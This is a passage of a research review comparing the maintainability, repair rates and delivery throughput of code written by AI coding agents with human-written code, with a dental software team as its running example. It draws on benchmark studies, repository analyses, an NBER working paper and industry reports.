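CodeThread and SWE-Maintain both compare working agent code with human code, but CodeThread finds a gap of about 5.5 points and SWE-Maintain finds no clear gap. The most comparable figure in SWE-Maintain is −1.1 points for the new task alone, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6.

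Differences in test coverage are the best-supported explanation. SWE-Maintain accepts a test for a change only if it fails before the developers' fix and passes after it, so each change has at least one test that exercises the new behaviour. CodeThread relies on the project's existing tests, which may never check how a function handles bad input. Patel and colleagues found differences of this kind in code that had passed their filter. Fuller tests would have shown that some of the code they count as working was broken, and SWE-Maintain would have put it among the inherited failures. But such differences account for only about a fifth of the failures they examined.

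CodeThread's filter may also exaggerate the gap, because it discards agent code that already resolves the later issue. In those cases the agent's version would have been the better starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, the four models had results for only 186 to 233 of the 441 tasks, so the filters could matter a good deal. Patel and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but did not measure its effect. SWE-Maintain excluded only ten pairs for a similar reason, and its result hardly changed.

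Project size and the size of the changes also fit the pattern. SWE-Maintain's projects are small, and its typical change touches 17 lines in one file. Of CodeThread's two bigger benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro had the larger average drop, and its fixes span about five files, compared with just over one in SWE-bench Verified. But neither study varied size alone, and SWE-bench Pro differs in other ways.

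CodeThread and SWE-Maintain also differ in how closely the second task relates to the first. In CodeThread, the second task concerns functions that the agent has just rewritten, while 55 of SWE-Maintain's 200 later changes were unrelated to the earlier ones. That could make a real disadvantage of building on agent-written code look smaller. But SWE-Maintain's agents did better when their earlier change had touched the functions that the next task needed, which is the opposite of what would happen if that code were hard to change.

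Of the differences between the studies, the choice of models is the hardest to assess. The studies have no models in common, and CodeThread's results range from almost no gap for GPT-5 to a large one for GLM 4.7. SWE-Maintain's two models are newer, but two are too few to show that newer models write better code to build on.

In both studies, scores for complexity and size did not predict later failures. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on six matched pairs of code, one cleaner than the other, across 33 tasks. Cleaner code did not change whether the agents finished, but agents working on it returned about a third less often to files they had already edited. Untidy structure may therefore make a change take more work before it makes failure more likely, and a study that records only success would miss that extra work.

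The practical advice for the dental team is to test how the reminder code handles problems such as a missing phone number or a cancelled booking, and to run every old test after each change. SWE-Maintain's agents could not run the earlier hidden tests, so nobody knows how much of the gap this would close.

### Who writes and who maintains

In all of these experiments, agents do the maintenance. Patel and colleagues did not test people working on agent-written code because that would have required recruiting many developers.

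In the closest experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. One group wrote or adapted the code themselves with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, which resembles assisted hand-coding. The other group had an agent that edited the files directly. All the students then answered questions about their own code and extended it in 20 minutes, with only the chatbot to help.

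The agent group finished the first task faster and more accurately but understood its code much less well. It did somewhat better on the extension, but only because it started with more working code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent group did worse on the extension.

This result raises concerns about how well people understand the code they make, but it is weak evidence about the code itself. The students extended what they had just made, so the experiment can't distinguish code that is hard to change from students who never learned how it works. It also tested students rather than professionals, on a toy program, with the older model GPT-4.1. A better test would give professional developers code that neither they nor their coworkers wrote, as Borg et al. did for code written with AI assistants.

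| | A person maintains it | An agent maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | Borg and colleagues compared code written with and without an assistant and found no significant difference | Tested in CodeThread, SWE-Maintain and ChainSWE |
| An agent wrote it | No direct test; Balepur and colleagues come closest | Tested in the same three studies, with lower success overall |

The right-hand column shows what happens when a different writer produces the earlier code but the same maintainer changes it. Nobody has compared across a row by having people and agents make the same later changes to the same code. CodeThread's human baseline can't provide this comparison because its tests, like those in the earlier benchmarks, fit the developers' own fixes.

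The human code in these studies comes from project histories, and the researchers did not separate code that people wrote with AI help from code they wrote without it. The experiments therefore can't show whether an agent could more easily extend code from assisted hand-coding than agent-written code.

The gap in the lower left of the table matters because people often change code that agents wrote. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) followed more than 1,000 files in 100 popular repositories and found that people made the large majority of later changes to agent-written files.

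## What happened to agent-written code in public repositories

Public repositories contain many examples of people changing code that agents wrote, a case the experiments left out. Agents usually leave a trace on GitHub, such as a bot account, a branch name or a co-author line in a commit, so researchers can identify and track their code. Real reviewers accepted this code and real users ran it. But nobody assigned the agents at random, so differences between agent-written and human-written code may come from the project or the task rather than the author.

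As in those experiments, the "human" code includes some that people wrote with AI help, because autocomplete and pasted chat answers leave no trace. The records are therefore a poor test of AI in general, but they come closer to comparing agents with assisted hand-coding than a trial with an AI-free group does.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) followed 806 GitHub projects that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor rules file, which gives the AI standing instructions. The comparison group was 1,380 projects that never committed such a file but used the same programming languages and had similar activity over the previous six months. Cursor released its agent mode in November 2024 and made it the default in February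 2025, so many adopters started with chat-driven editing, and none had the agents of late 2026.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in adopters with the change in similar non-adopters over the same months. If complexity grows by half in the adopters and by a tenth in the others, the method attributes only the extra growth to Cursor. This works if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Cursor. Their trends did not differ significantly before adoption, which supports that assumption but can't prove it.

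In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as the comparison predicted, but the gain had faded after two months. The quality problems lasted, with projects averaging 30.3% more static-analysis warnings and 41.6% higher cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is for a person to follow, after adoption. Duplication didn't rise significantly, but the tool usually counts only blocks of at least ten repeated statements, so it could miss two copies of the dental team's reminder rule.

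To test whether this debt caused the slowdown, He and colleagues fitted a second model relating complexity and warnings in one month to lines added in the next. The model uses older values of both measures to reduce the risk that one unusually busy month drives all the figures. Projects whose complexity or warnings rose added fewer lines the following month, which is direct field evidence for the simple cost model's premise that messy code slows later changes.

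The effect is too small to explain why the whole gain vanished, though. According to He and colleagues, complexity would have to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the boost from Cursor. By the model's coefficients, the actual rise in complexity would cut the next month's added lines by only about a fifth. The researchers suspect that many developers also got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Output stayed higher in months when somebody was still editing the Cursor rules, which fits their explanation, although people may edit the rules in months when they are busy.

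Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. With codebase size held constant, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, but it still raised complexity by about 9%. More features normally bring more warnings, so the 9% is a better guide to whether the code itself was worse. Lines added are also a crude measure of progress, since a team that spends a month simplifying its code adds few. The median adopter had three contributors. Volunteers can drop a tool that annoys them, and they may review less strictly than a company with paying customers.

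### Agents in projects that already used AI

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents*, by members of the same group, applies this method to agents that open their own pull requests. Most of the projects adopted them between April and July 2025. Of the 518 adopters, 401 showed no trace of an earlier AI editor and 117 had already used one. The researchers compared those 117 with 73 similar projects that also used AI editors but had not adopted agents. Among the repository studies, this is the closest comparison of agents with assisted hand-coding.

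Projects that were new to AI added 77% more lines of code after they adopted agents, and their complexity rose by 35%. Projects that already used AI editors had no measurable gain in output, but their complexity rose by 43%. Warnings rose by 18% in the first group and 19% in the second, although the second increase could be due to chance.

Teams that added agents to their existing AI tools ended up with more complicated code, but not more code. Agents can't have caused all of the increase, because complexity in these projects was already unusually high two months before their first agent pull request. The comparison is also based on only 73 projects.

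In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same projects to see whether it mattered how teams set up their agents. They looked for committed files that tell an AI tool about the project, such as its coding conventions. Among projects new to AI, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them. Warnings rose 1.7 times as much without the files, while the gain in commits was similar. The researchers treat the result as a hypothesis, because careful teams are more likely to write instructions and might have kept their code tidier anyway. The hypothesis is plausible, since Orlanski and colleagues also got cleaner code from better prompts in SlopCodeBench, where they controlled the instructions themselves.

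### Reverts, repairs and easy tasks

Agents look better in data on individual changes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests from five agents and from people for 90 days. The paper appeared in September 2026, but its 37,623 pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025.

| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Share reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed, all pull requests |
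|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 96 |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 61 |

Only Codex's lower rate and Devin's higher rate differ significantly from the human rate. Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if the message of a later commit to its most-changed file described a revert. This method misses buggy code that somebody rewrote without calling it a revert, and in a frequently edited file it may count a revert of somebody else's change. The human pull requests come from 810 projects that also received agent pull requests, but more than half of the agent pull requests in the table come from other projects.

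Kraishan searched the added lines for eight kinds of pattern that can signal a security problem, such as a password in the code. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was higher, at 9.5%, but its pull requests were also far larger, and a larger change is more likely to contain a risky line.

Pull request size distorts the churn figures in the opposite direction. Kraishan measures churn as the number of later commits to the most-changed file per 100 lines changed in the pull request. Claude Code had the lowest median churn, at 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people. But two later commits give a score of 0.4 for a 495-line change and 3.8 for a 52-line one, so a large change can look more stable than a small one even if people return to both equally often.

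Agents may also look better than they are because people give them easier tasks. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents most often help with documentation, dependency management and testing. Suppose maintainers revert 2% of such routine changes and 15% of new features, whoever wrote them. If 70% of agents' changes and 30% of people's changes are routine, maintainers would revert 5.9% of agents' changes and 11.1% of people's. These figures are invented, but they nearly reproduce the gap between Codex and people while assuming no difference in quality.

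Review also filters the sample, because only merged pull requests can be reverted. In Kraishan's data, maintainers merged 76% of people's pull requests but only 43% of Copilot's, so Copilot's revert rate leaves out more than half of its pull requests, probably including many of its worst.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, used the same public collection of agent pull requests, AIDev, but got a less favorable result. They looked for pull requests that repaired a fault in the merged one within 30 days. Two of the researchers and a language model checked whether the candidates were genuine repairs. A later fix touched the same file after 22.9% of agent merges, but after this check, only 4.5% of agent merges had a fix that repaired the change itself.

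In the months with data on both, 3.7% of agent merges and 2.3% of human merges needed such a repair. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The extra work is modest, roughly one more repair a month for a team that merges 20 changes a week. Comparing repairs within the same projects avoids one of the weaknesses in Kraishan's revert figures, but it doesn't account for agents getting easier tasks, which could hide a larger gap.

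Maintainers reverted Codex's changes least often, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified repairs more often after its merges (5.5%) than after those of any other agent. Teams may revert a change that is wrong altogether and repair one that is mostly right.

Neither count includes faults that nobody has noticed. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged agent changes that were supposed to make software faster. Eighteen met the researchers' criterion for delivering the improvement, three fell short of the claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed the software's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Maintainers had accepted all 30, so a low revert rate is weak evidence that changes do what their descriptions claim.

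### Files and lines over several months

In a May 2026 paper, Sawada and colleagues compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. They tracked 3,238 later commits to these files over at least six months. In the first month, agents' files received about half as many commits as people's files, and the gap narrowed from the fourth month. New features were the most common reason for changing agents' files, accounting for 21.8% of commits, compared with 15.1% for people's files. Bug fixes accounted for 11.7% of commits to agents' files and 16.8% of commits to people's files.

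The agents' files may have had fewer changes and fixes because they worked well. Sawada and colleagues also suggest that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, or that some of the files may be unused. A feature commit may also add something the agent should have included originally. The sample leaves out Codex because the commits didn't show whether Codex or a developer had made them.

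These results contrast with a popular claim that AI code is disposable, with developers merging it quickly and soon rewriting it. One source of that claim is GitClear, which sells tools for analysing code history and so has an interest in concern about code quality. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), GitClear's reports measure total churn across millions of changed lines, including how much code changes again within two weeks. A rise in total churn as AI use spreads doesn't show that AI wrote the lines that changed, because developers might also be committing rougher drafts or working on younger products.

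Rahman and colleagues checked the two-week claim using pull requests with known authors. Within 14 days of a merge, developers or agents had changed 9.6% of lines written by people, 8.3% of lines from agents that a person supervises, and 12.0% of lines from Devin, which takes on whole tasks by itself. Agents' code was no more likely than people's to be changed in that time, except possibly Devin's.

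*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) has the most recent line-by-line data, covering 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents' lines were changed or deleted at about the same rate as people's lines in the same projects, but more often to fix bugs. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. After adjustment for project and file type, the rate of bug-fix changes was 49% higher for agents' lines (confidence interval 5% to 112%). Agents' commits also introduced 1.5 times as many serious security warnings per line of source code as people's.

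Xia and Miller also looked for signs that the maintenance burden accumulates. When the share of a codebase written by agents rose by 10 percentage points, the odds that a commit in the following month was a fix were about 8% higher. People's commits showed nearly the same increase, so some of the extra work fell to them. Review seemed to help. With each 10-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review, agents' lines needed about 6% more maintenance relative to people's. Projects that skip review may be careless in other ways, so this doesn't prove that review itself reduces maintenance.

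In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) scanned 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 projects, up to March 2026. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem that static analysis could detect, and 22.7% of those problems were still in the latest version. The commits removed slightly more maintainability problems than they added, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

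Undefined names were the most common type of error that could make a program fail. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, for example, Devin added a call that passed an undefined variable, `cache`, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. Liu and colleagues did not analyse human commits, so their figures can't show whether people would have left fewer such errors.

### Why the results clash

| Study | What it followed | Period | Result for agents |
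|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Whole projects | Adoptions from January 2024 to March 2025 | Brief gain in output, lasting rise in complexity and warnings |
| Kraishan | Pull requests, for 90 days | Opened December 2024 to July 2025 | Revert rates from 6.1% to 14.5%, against 11.5% for people |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests, for 30 days | Merged December 2024 to July 2025 | 1.62 times the odds of a verified repair |
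| Sawada and colleagues | New files, for at least six months | Created by July 2025 | Fewer changes and a smaller share of fixes |
| Xia and Miller | Lines, for up to a year | May 2025 to May 2026 | Similar rate of change, more bug fixes |

Some of these results are compatible. If agents let a team make 50% more changes of the same quality, a project might collect about 50% more warnings while its revert rate stayed the same. Developers also have no reason to revert complicated code that works. A team could therefore see good results for each change while the codebase gets harder to work in.

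The different periods explain part of the disagreement, since Cursor in 2024 was a weaker tool than the agents of 2026. But the periods can't explain why Kraishan got different results from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues using largely the same months of AIDev data. They used different measures and compared different projects.

Rahman and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by running 88 versions of one analysis on the same 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects. The versions differed in how they tracked each line, whether they gave every line or every pull request equal weight, and whether they compared code within or across projects. Lines from supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than people's lines in nearly every version, though the difference was often not significant.

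The results for Devin depended on the method of analysis. One pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and few of those had changed, so counting each line equally made Devin's code look stable. Treating each line as independent evidence also made the results look more certain than they were, because one commit often changes hundreds of lines in the same project. Under that assumption, Devin's lines changed significantly sooner than people's in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. After adjusting for lines that came from the same project, this was true in only three, about as many as chance would produce.

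Comparisons within projects showed no significant difference between Devin's code and people's, but this doesn't show that Devin's code is equally durable. Only 31 projects contained both, so the analysis could have detected only a gap of about threefold or more.

Rahman and colleagues also applied the other teams' methods to their own data. The differences in churn that Kraishan found between agents disappeared when they adjusted for differences between projects. Xia and Miller's finding about bug fixes depended on how commits were classified. With labels based mainly on keywords, agents' code had 32% less corrective maintenance than people's, and with labels from language models it had 37% more, but neither difference was statistically significant. After correcting for labelling errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about one in four changes fixed a defect, for both agents' and people's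 code. Labelling errors are less likely to explain the extra repairs that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified, so agents' code probably does need somewhat more repair, but how much more is uncertain.

Projects also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the repository wandb/weave, later commits changed 17.2% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93.2% of those written by people. In mini-qr, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%, although the supervised agents had written only 30 lines there. The dental team would learn more by tracking repairs to changes made by its own agents and developers, and comparing them on similar types of task, than by adopting a published average.

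People made most of the later changes to agents' code. They made 83% of the later commits to agents' files in Sawada and colleagues' sample, and 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' lines in Rahman and colleagues' study. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code made 69.6% of the verified repairs to it, which is compatible with the other results because a repair is only one kind of later change.

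Agents may be taking over more of the maintenance. In Xia and Miller's newer data, agents' commits accounted for nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines, but Xia and Miller counted lines instead of commits and chose projects that used agents regularly. In the 2025 data, people still did most of the maintenance, so hard-to-follow code would have slowed them down even if agents had written it quickly.

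## Whether more code becomes more delivered software

Repository records show what happens to code changes after they are merged, but the dental clinics pay for the features they receive. If agents help the team merge twice as many changes but the clinics get only a few more features, each feature costs almost as much as before, and the team has more code to maintain.

The largest attempt to measure the gap between code written and software delivered is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a May 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that autocomplete increased developers' commits by about 40%. Adding interactive (supervised) agents raised the gain to 140%, and adding autonomous (delegated) agents raised it to 180%. But releases, the numbered versions that a project publishes for its users, rose by only 30%.

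### How the GitHub study matched developers

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's private data on who used Copilot. They dated each adoption by the first sign of it in the data, such as a Copilot subscription, an instruction file for Claude Code or a first pull request from an autonomous agent. They paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool and had been about as active in the 12 weeks before the adoption.

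The matched developer also had to have opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. The shared date matters because people often try a new tool when they are busy, and comparing them with developers in an ordinary week would attribute the extra activity to the tool. The comparison uses the previous year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately, and those who weren't may have been less active in general.

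The researchers measured each developer's weekly output as a percentage of their average before adoption, then subtracted the change in the matched developer's output. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the novelty has worn off. As a check, they ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, but Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. Busy spells could therefore explain some of the AI gains, but probably not most of them.

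The step from autocomplete to interactive agents comes close to comparing agents with assisted hand-coding. The agent adopters' baseline is a few weeks in 2025, and their matched comparisons come from 2024. Autocomplete and chat assistants were widely used in both years, so the estimate mostly measures what agents added to those tools. The comparison is inexact because the researchers couldn't see which of these developers had used an assistant. The autocomplete estimate also comes from different developers, who adopted Copilot in 2022. The cumulative figures add the separate estimates together.

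| Measure | Gain from autocomplete | Further gain from interactive agents | Further gain from autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate |

Autonomous agents couldn't publish releases, so the 30% is the sum of the first two columns. The drop from 180% to 30% therefore makes agents look slightly worse than they are, but the drop for interactive agents alone, from 109% to 20%, is almost as steep.

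By these figures, each release involved about seven times as many changed lines after developers adopted interactive agents as before (8.4 ÷ 1.2). The ratio is rough because the release estimate covers only developers who had published a release shortly before they adopted the tool (2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code users). If much of the extra code stays in the product, somebody has to maintain it in return for only a modest gain in what users receive.

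### Reasons to doubt the 30%

Releases are a crude measure of delivery. A team that releases monthly will publish twelve versions a year however much work goes into each. Fixed schedules like this may explain some of the apparent loss between commits and releases. Many commercial products, probably including the dental software, reach users through continuous updates and never appear as a release on GitHub.

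The commit figures, by contrast, probably overstate the gain for a team like the dental one. Demirer and colleagues average each person's percentage change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain would be 55%, but their combined commits would rise by only about 11%, from 101 a week to 112. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, who averaged about 21 commits a week.

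The release gain also came mainly from people who adopted Claude Code, whose releases rose 29%. The gain was 1% for Copilot's interactive agent and 0.2% for Codex, both indistinguishable from zero. Claude Code may be better at helping people finish work, but its early users may also be more skilled, and the study can't separate these explanations.

In this study, the gain in commits from interactive agents lasted, at 115% in the first ten weeks and 109% in weeks 21 to 30. He et al. found that the extra output from Cursor faded after two months. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Better models probably explain part of the difference between the studies, and gains could be larger still with the stronger models of late 2026.

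App store data provide a separate check on whether extra software reaches users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps are worse or users have no more attention to give. This matters less to a team that already has paying clinics than to someone launching a new product.

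### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with an idea from economics, that the weakest link in a chain of production limits its output. In their model, lines of code go into files, files into commits, commits into pull requests, and so on up to releases. At each step, people have to add effort, such as reviewing, fitting changes together and deciding what to ship. If the earlier step produces A times as much and people's effort stays the same, output at the next step grows by this factor:

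G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is the weight of the earlier step's output, and 1 − θ is the weight of people's effort. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one ingredient makes up for a shortage of the other. Nuts and bolts have an elasticity of zero, because extra bolts are useless without nuts. If σ is 1 or more, enough code can make up for any shortage of review. Below 1, there is a ceiling.

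Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If code and human effort have equal weight (θ = 0.5) and an agent triples the code, then A^ρ is 1/27, or 0.037, and the bracket is 0.5 × 0.037 + 0.5 = 0.519. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.24, a gain of 24%. With unlimited code, A^ρ falls to zero, and the gain is only 26%.

The picture changes if people's capacity grows too. These are results from the same formula, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25:

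| Code | Human effort | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as much | Unchanged | 24% |
| Unlimited | Unchanged | 26% |
| Unchanged | 50% more | 16% |
| Three times as much | 50% more | 82% |
| Three times as much | Twice as much | 131% |

In this example, a team that has already tripled its code gains far more from extra review capacity than from a faster agent.

The researchers' fitted weight on the earlier step is higher, at 0.75, but the loss repeats at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases. With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they must help with some of the later steps as well as with writing code. Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from commits and pull requests, which agents raised by much more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code.

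The elasticity is a rough estimate, which the researchers treat as suggestive. They fitted two parameters to five data points, using only the autocomplete results. The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. With equal weights, unlimited code could raise output by 26% at an elasticity of 0.25, 100% at 0.5 and 700% at 0.75.

The model also holds people's effort fixed, which is its least realistic assumption for this purpose. If an agent saves a developer two hours of typing a day, she can spend those hours reviewing, and the table shows that this could be worth more than the extra code. Company data can help show whether developers do this or start more tasks instead.

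### More changes and more failures

Company data cover the private software that the GitHub study misses, but most come from firms with products to sell. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, belongs to Google, which sells AI coding tools and cloud services. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative research. They say AI magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems of struggling ones.

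Harvey (2025) sums up the main finding of *DORA 2025* as higher throughput (teams get changes out faster and more often), but often with lower stability (more of those changes fail or need urgent repair). Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvements were real but not huge. The survey measured them in standard deviations, so they don't translate into hours or money. It also compared people who used more AI with people who used less, and organisations that use a lot of AI may differ in other ways.

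DORA's report on the return on AI investment followed in May 2026. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), it describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months, after which output climbs. A team that tries agents for six weeks may therefore give up before output climbs. Higher output wouldn't by itself show that maintenance had become cheaper, though. DORA doesn't appear to have published a 2026 edition of its annual survey by early December, so its main survey evidence predates the current agents.

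In DORA's model, the change failure rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in the live product, rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). The number of failures also depends on how many changes a team ships. If the dental team ships 100 changes a month, a 5% rate means five failures. If agents double the changes and the rate rises to 6%, the team has twelve. Five of the seven extra failures come from shipping more changes and two from the higher rate, so failures would increase even if the rate stayed at 5%.

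Faros, which sells software that measures engineering teams, gives much more alarming figures. Its report *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, developers completed 34% more tasks and 66% more epics, which are large features that take several weeks. Monthly incidents, meaning failures in live systems, were 58% higher, and bugs per developer were 54% higher.

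The headline figure, a 243% rise in incidents per pull request, is hard to reconcile with the others. If incidents rose by 58% and developers merged 16% more pull requests each, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%. The 243% figure may come from a few teams that started with almost no incidents, or from a different set of teams. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* attributes nearly identical incident figures to DORA, so anyone who cites both sources is probably counting one dataset twice.

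Faros also reports an 861% rise in churn, which it defines as lines deleted divided by lines added. Churn usually measures how soon new code is changed again. By Faros's definition, a team that used to delete 10 lines for every 100 it added would now delete 96, so its codebase would hardly grow. Faros suggests that developers may be replacing poor AI code, clearing out old systems they never had time to touch, or polishing work they shipped too early. Its data can't distinguish between these explanations. Having to replace poor AI code would be a drawback of AI, but clearing out old systems might greatly improve the codebase.

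Two features of the method make the results look worse, or at least more certain, than they are. Faros has no comparison group, so its figures include the effects of anything else that changed over the two years, such as lay-offs or a bigger product. It also published only the measures that had a statistically significant link with AI use. Nearly all the work was assisted or supervised, because agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests. Faros expects delegated agents to do worse, but didn't test that with this data.

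### Finished changes and waiting changes

In the Faros data, the extra work also seems to pile up in review. The median wait before anyone started reviewing a pull request rose 157%, and the median time in review rose 442%. Pull requests were 51% larger on average. In the roughly one-tenth of the data that records deployments, teams deployed new versions 11% less often.

Data from CircleCI, which runs the automated pipelines that build and test code changes, show a similar pile-up. Thoughtworks' *The delivery gap is the strategy gap*, a consultancy's commentary on CircleCI's annual report, gives the early-2026 baseline. Average pipeline activity had risen by 59% in a year, while activity on the main branch, the shared version of the code, had fallen by 7% for the median team. The share of successful builds was at a five-year low. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports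 that the top teams made most of the gains and the bottom half improved little or not at all.

By August 2026, part of this had reversed. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes CircleCI's analysis of more than 22 million pipeline runs from that month. Builds on the main branch were succeeding more often again, and developers were repairing broken ones sooner. But most teams weren't delivering faster. Since the first quarter, daily activity had grown by 40% on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, and by 17% on the main branch. The median main-branch pipeline ran about 1.7 times a day, the same as in the second quarter, and the top 5% ran theirs 10.4 times as often.

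CircleCI earns money when customers run pipelines, so it benefits if teams believe they need better ones. The blog post *More code, less delivery* points out that CircleCI's "throughput" counts pipeline runs, not deployments or features. An agent that pushes a fix, fails a test and pushes again adds runs without adding anything for users. A team that puts five changes into one merge may show less main-branch activity than a team that merges them separately. The rise on feature branches is therefore weak evidence of extra output, but the flat median on the main branch fits what Demirer and colleagues found for releases.

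Confident Commit uses Little's law, a result from the study of queues, to explain why unfinished work is costly:

average time to finish = average work in progress ÷ average number finished per week

If the dental team has 12 changes open and finishes 6 a week, each takes two weeks on average. If agents help it open 24 and it still finishes 6, the average rises to four weeks. The clinics wait longer for the same number of features. Meanwhile, the main code keeps changing, so older pull requests are more likely to conflict with it and need rework before merging. The law doesn't explain why the team finishes only six, and closing half the pull requests wouldn't by itself raise that number.

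Some companies do complete more code changes. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify then reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, monitoring, automated maintenance and ability to undo bad releases. That work is part of the cost of the extra changes, and a six-person team has less capacity to do it. Pressure also builds up on shared services such as GitHub, which recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the figure a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*).

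### What developers report

In Atlassian's 2026 survey of developers, the share who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that only 28% noticed clearly less friction than before they had AI. Engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

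That drop doesn't show that AI became less useful. To estimate the hours saved, developers have to imagine the same week without AI, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. After two years with AI, they may instead be comparing this week with last year's AI-assisted weeks. The two surveys may also have had different respondents. The 68% was probably too high, and the fall could be a correction.

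Answers about the present are more trustworthy, because people know whether pull requests are waiting for them. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, October 2026) describes a JetBrains report in which teams complained of pressure on reviews and worried about reliability. JetBrains sells programming tools and Atlassian sells software for tracking work, so both have reasons to ask about these problems. But the complaints agree with the review times Faros took from company systems, which don't depend on anyone's memory.

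None of these surveys or company datasets compares agents with assisted hand-coding. They count autocomplete, chat and agents together as AI use, so a team classed as a heavy user may delegate very few tasks to agents. They are useful for showing which part of the work gets slower as code takes less effort to produce.

### Whether review will stay the limit

Assisted hand-coding has less of a review problem because the developer reads most of the code as it appears. With an agent, that reading happens at the end, in a large pull request. Developers also come to understand code by writing it, so a careful reviewer has to spend some of the time the agent saved on understanding the code.

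The NBER model has a term for this. Where agents do the work and people check it, useful output at a step is:

useful output = min(a, φ × h)

Here a is what the agents produce, h is the hours people spend reviewing, and φ is how much agent output a person can check in an hour. Suppose agents open 40 pull requests a week, and a developer has five hours to review them and can check four an hour. Only 20 count, even if the agents get faster. If an automated reviewer first removes the obvious faults, so that she can check eight an hour, all 40 count. Review stops being a limit when φ is so large that people hardly need to look.

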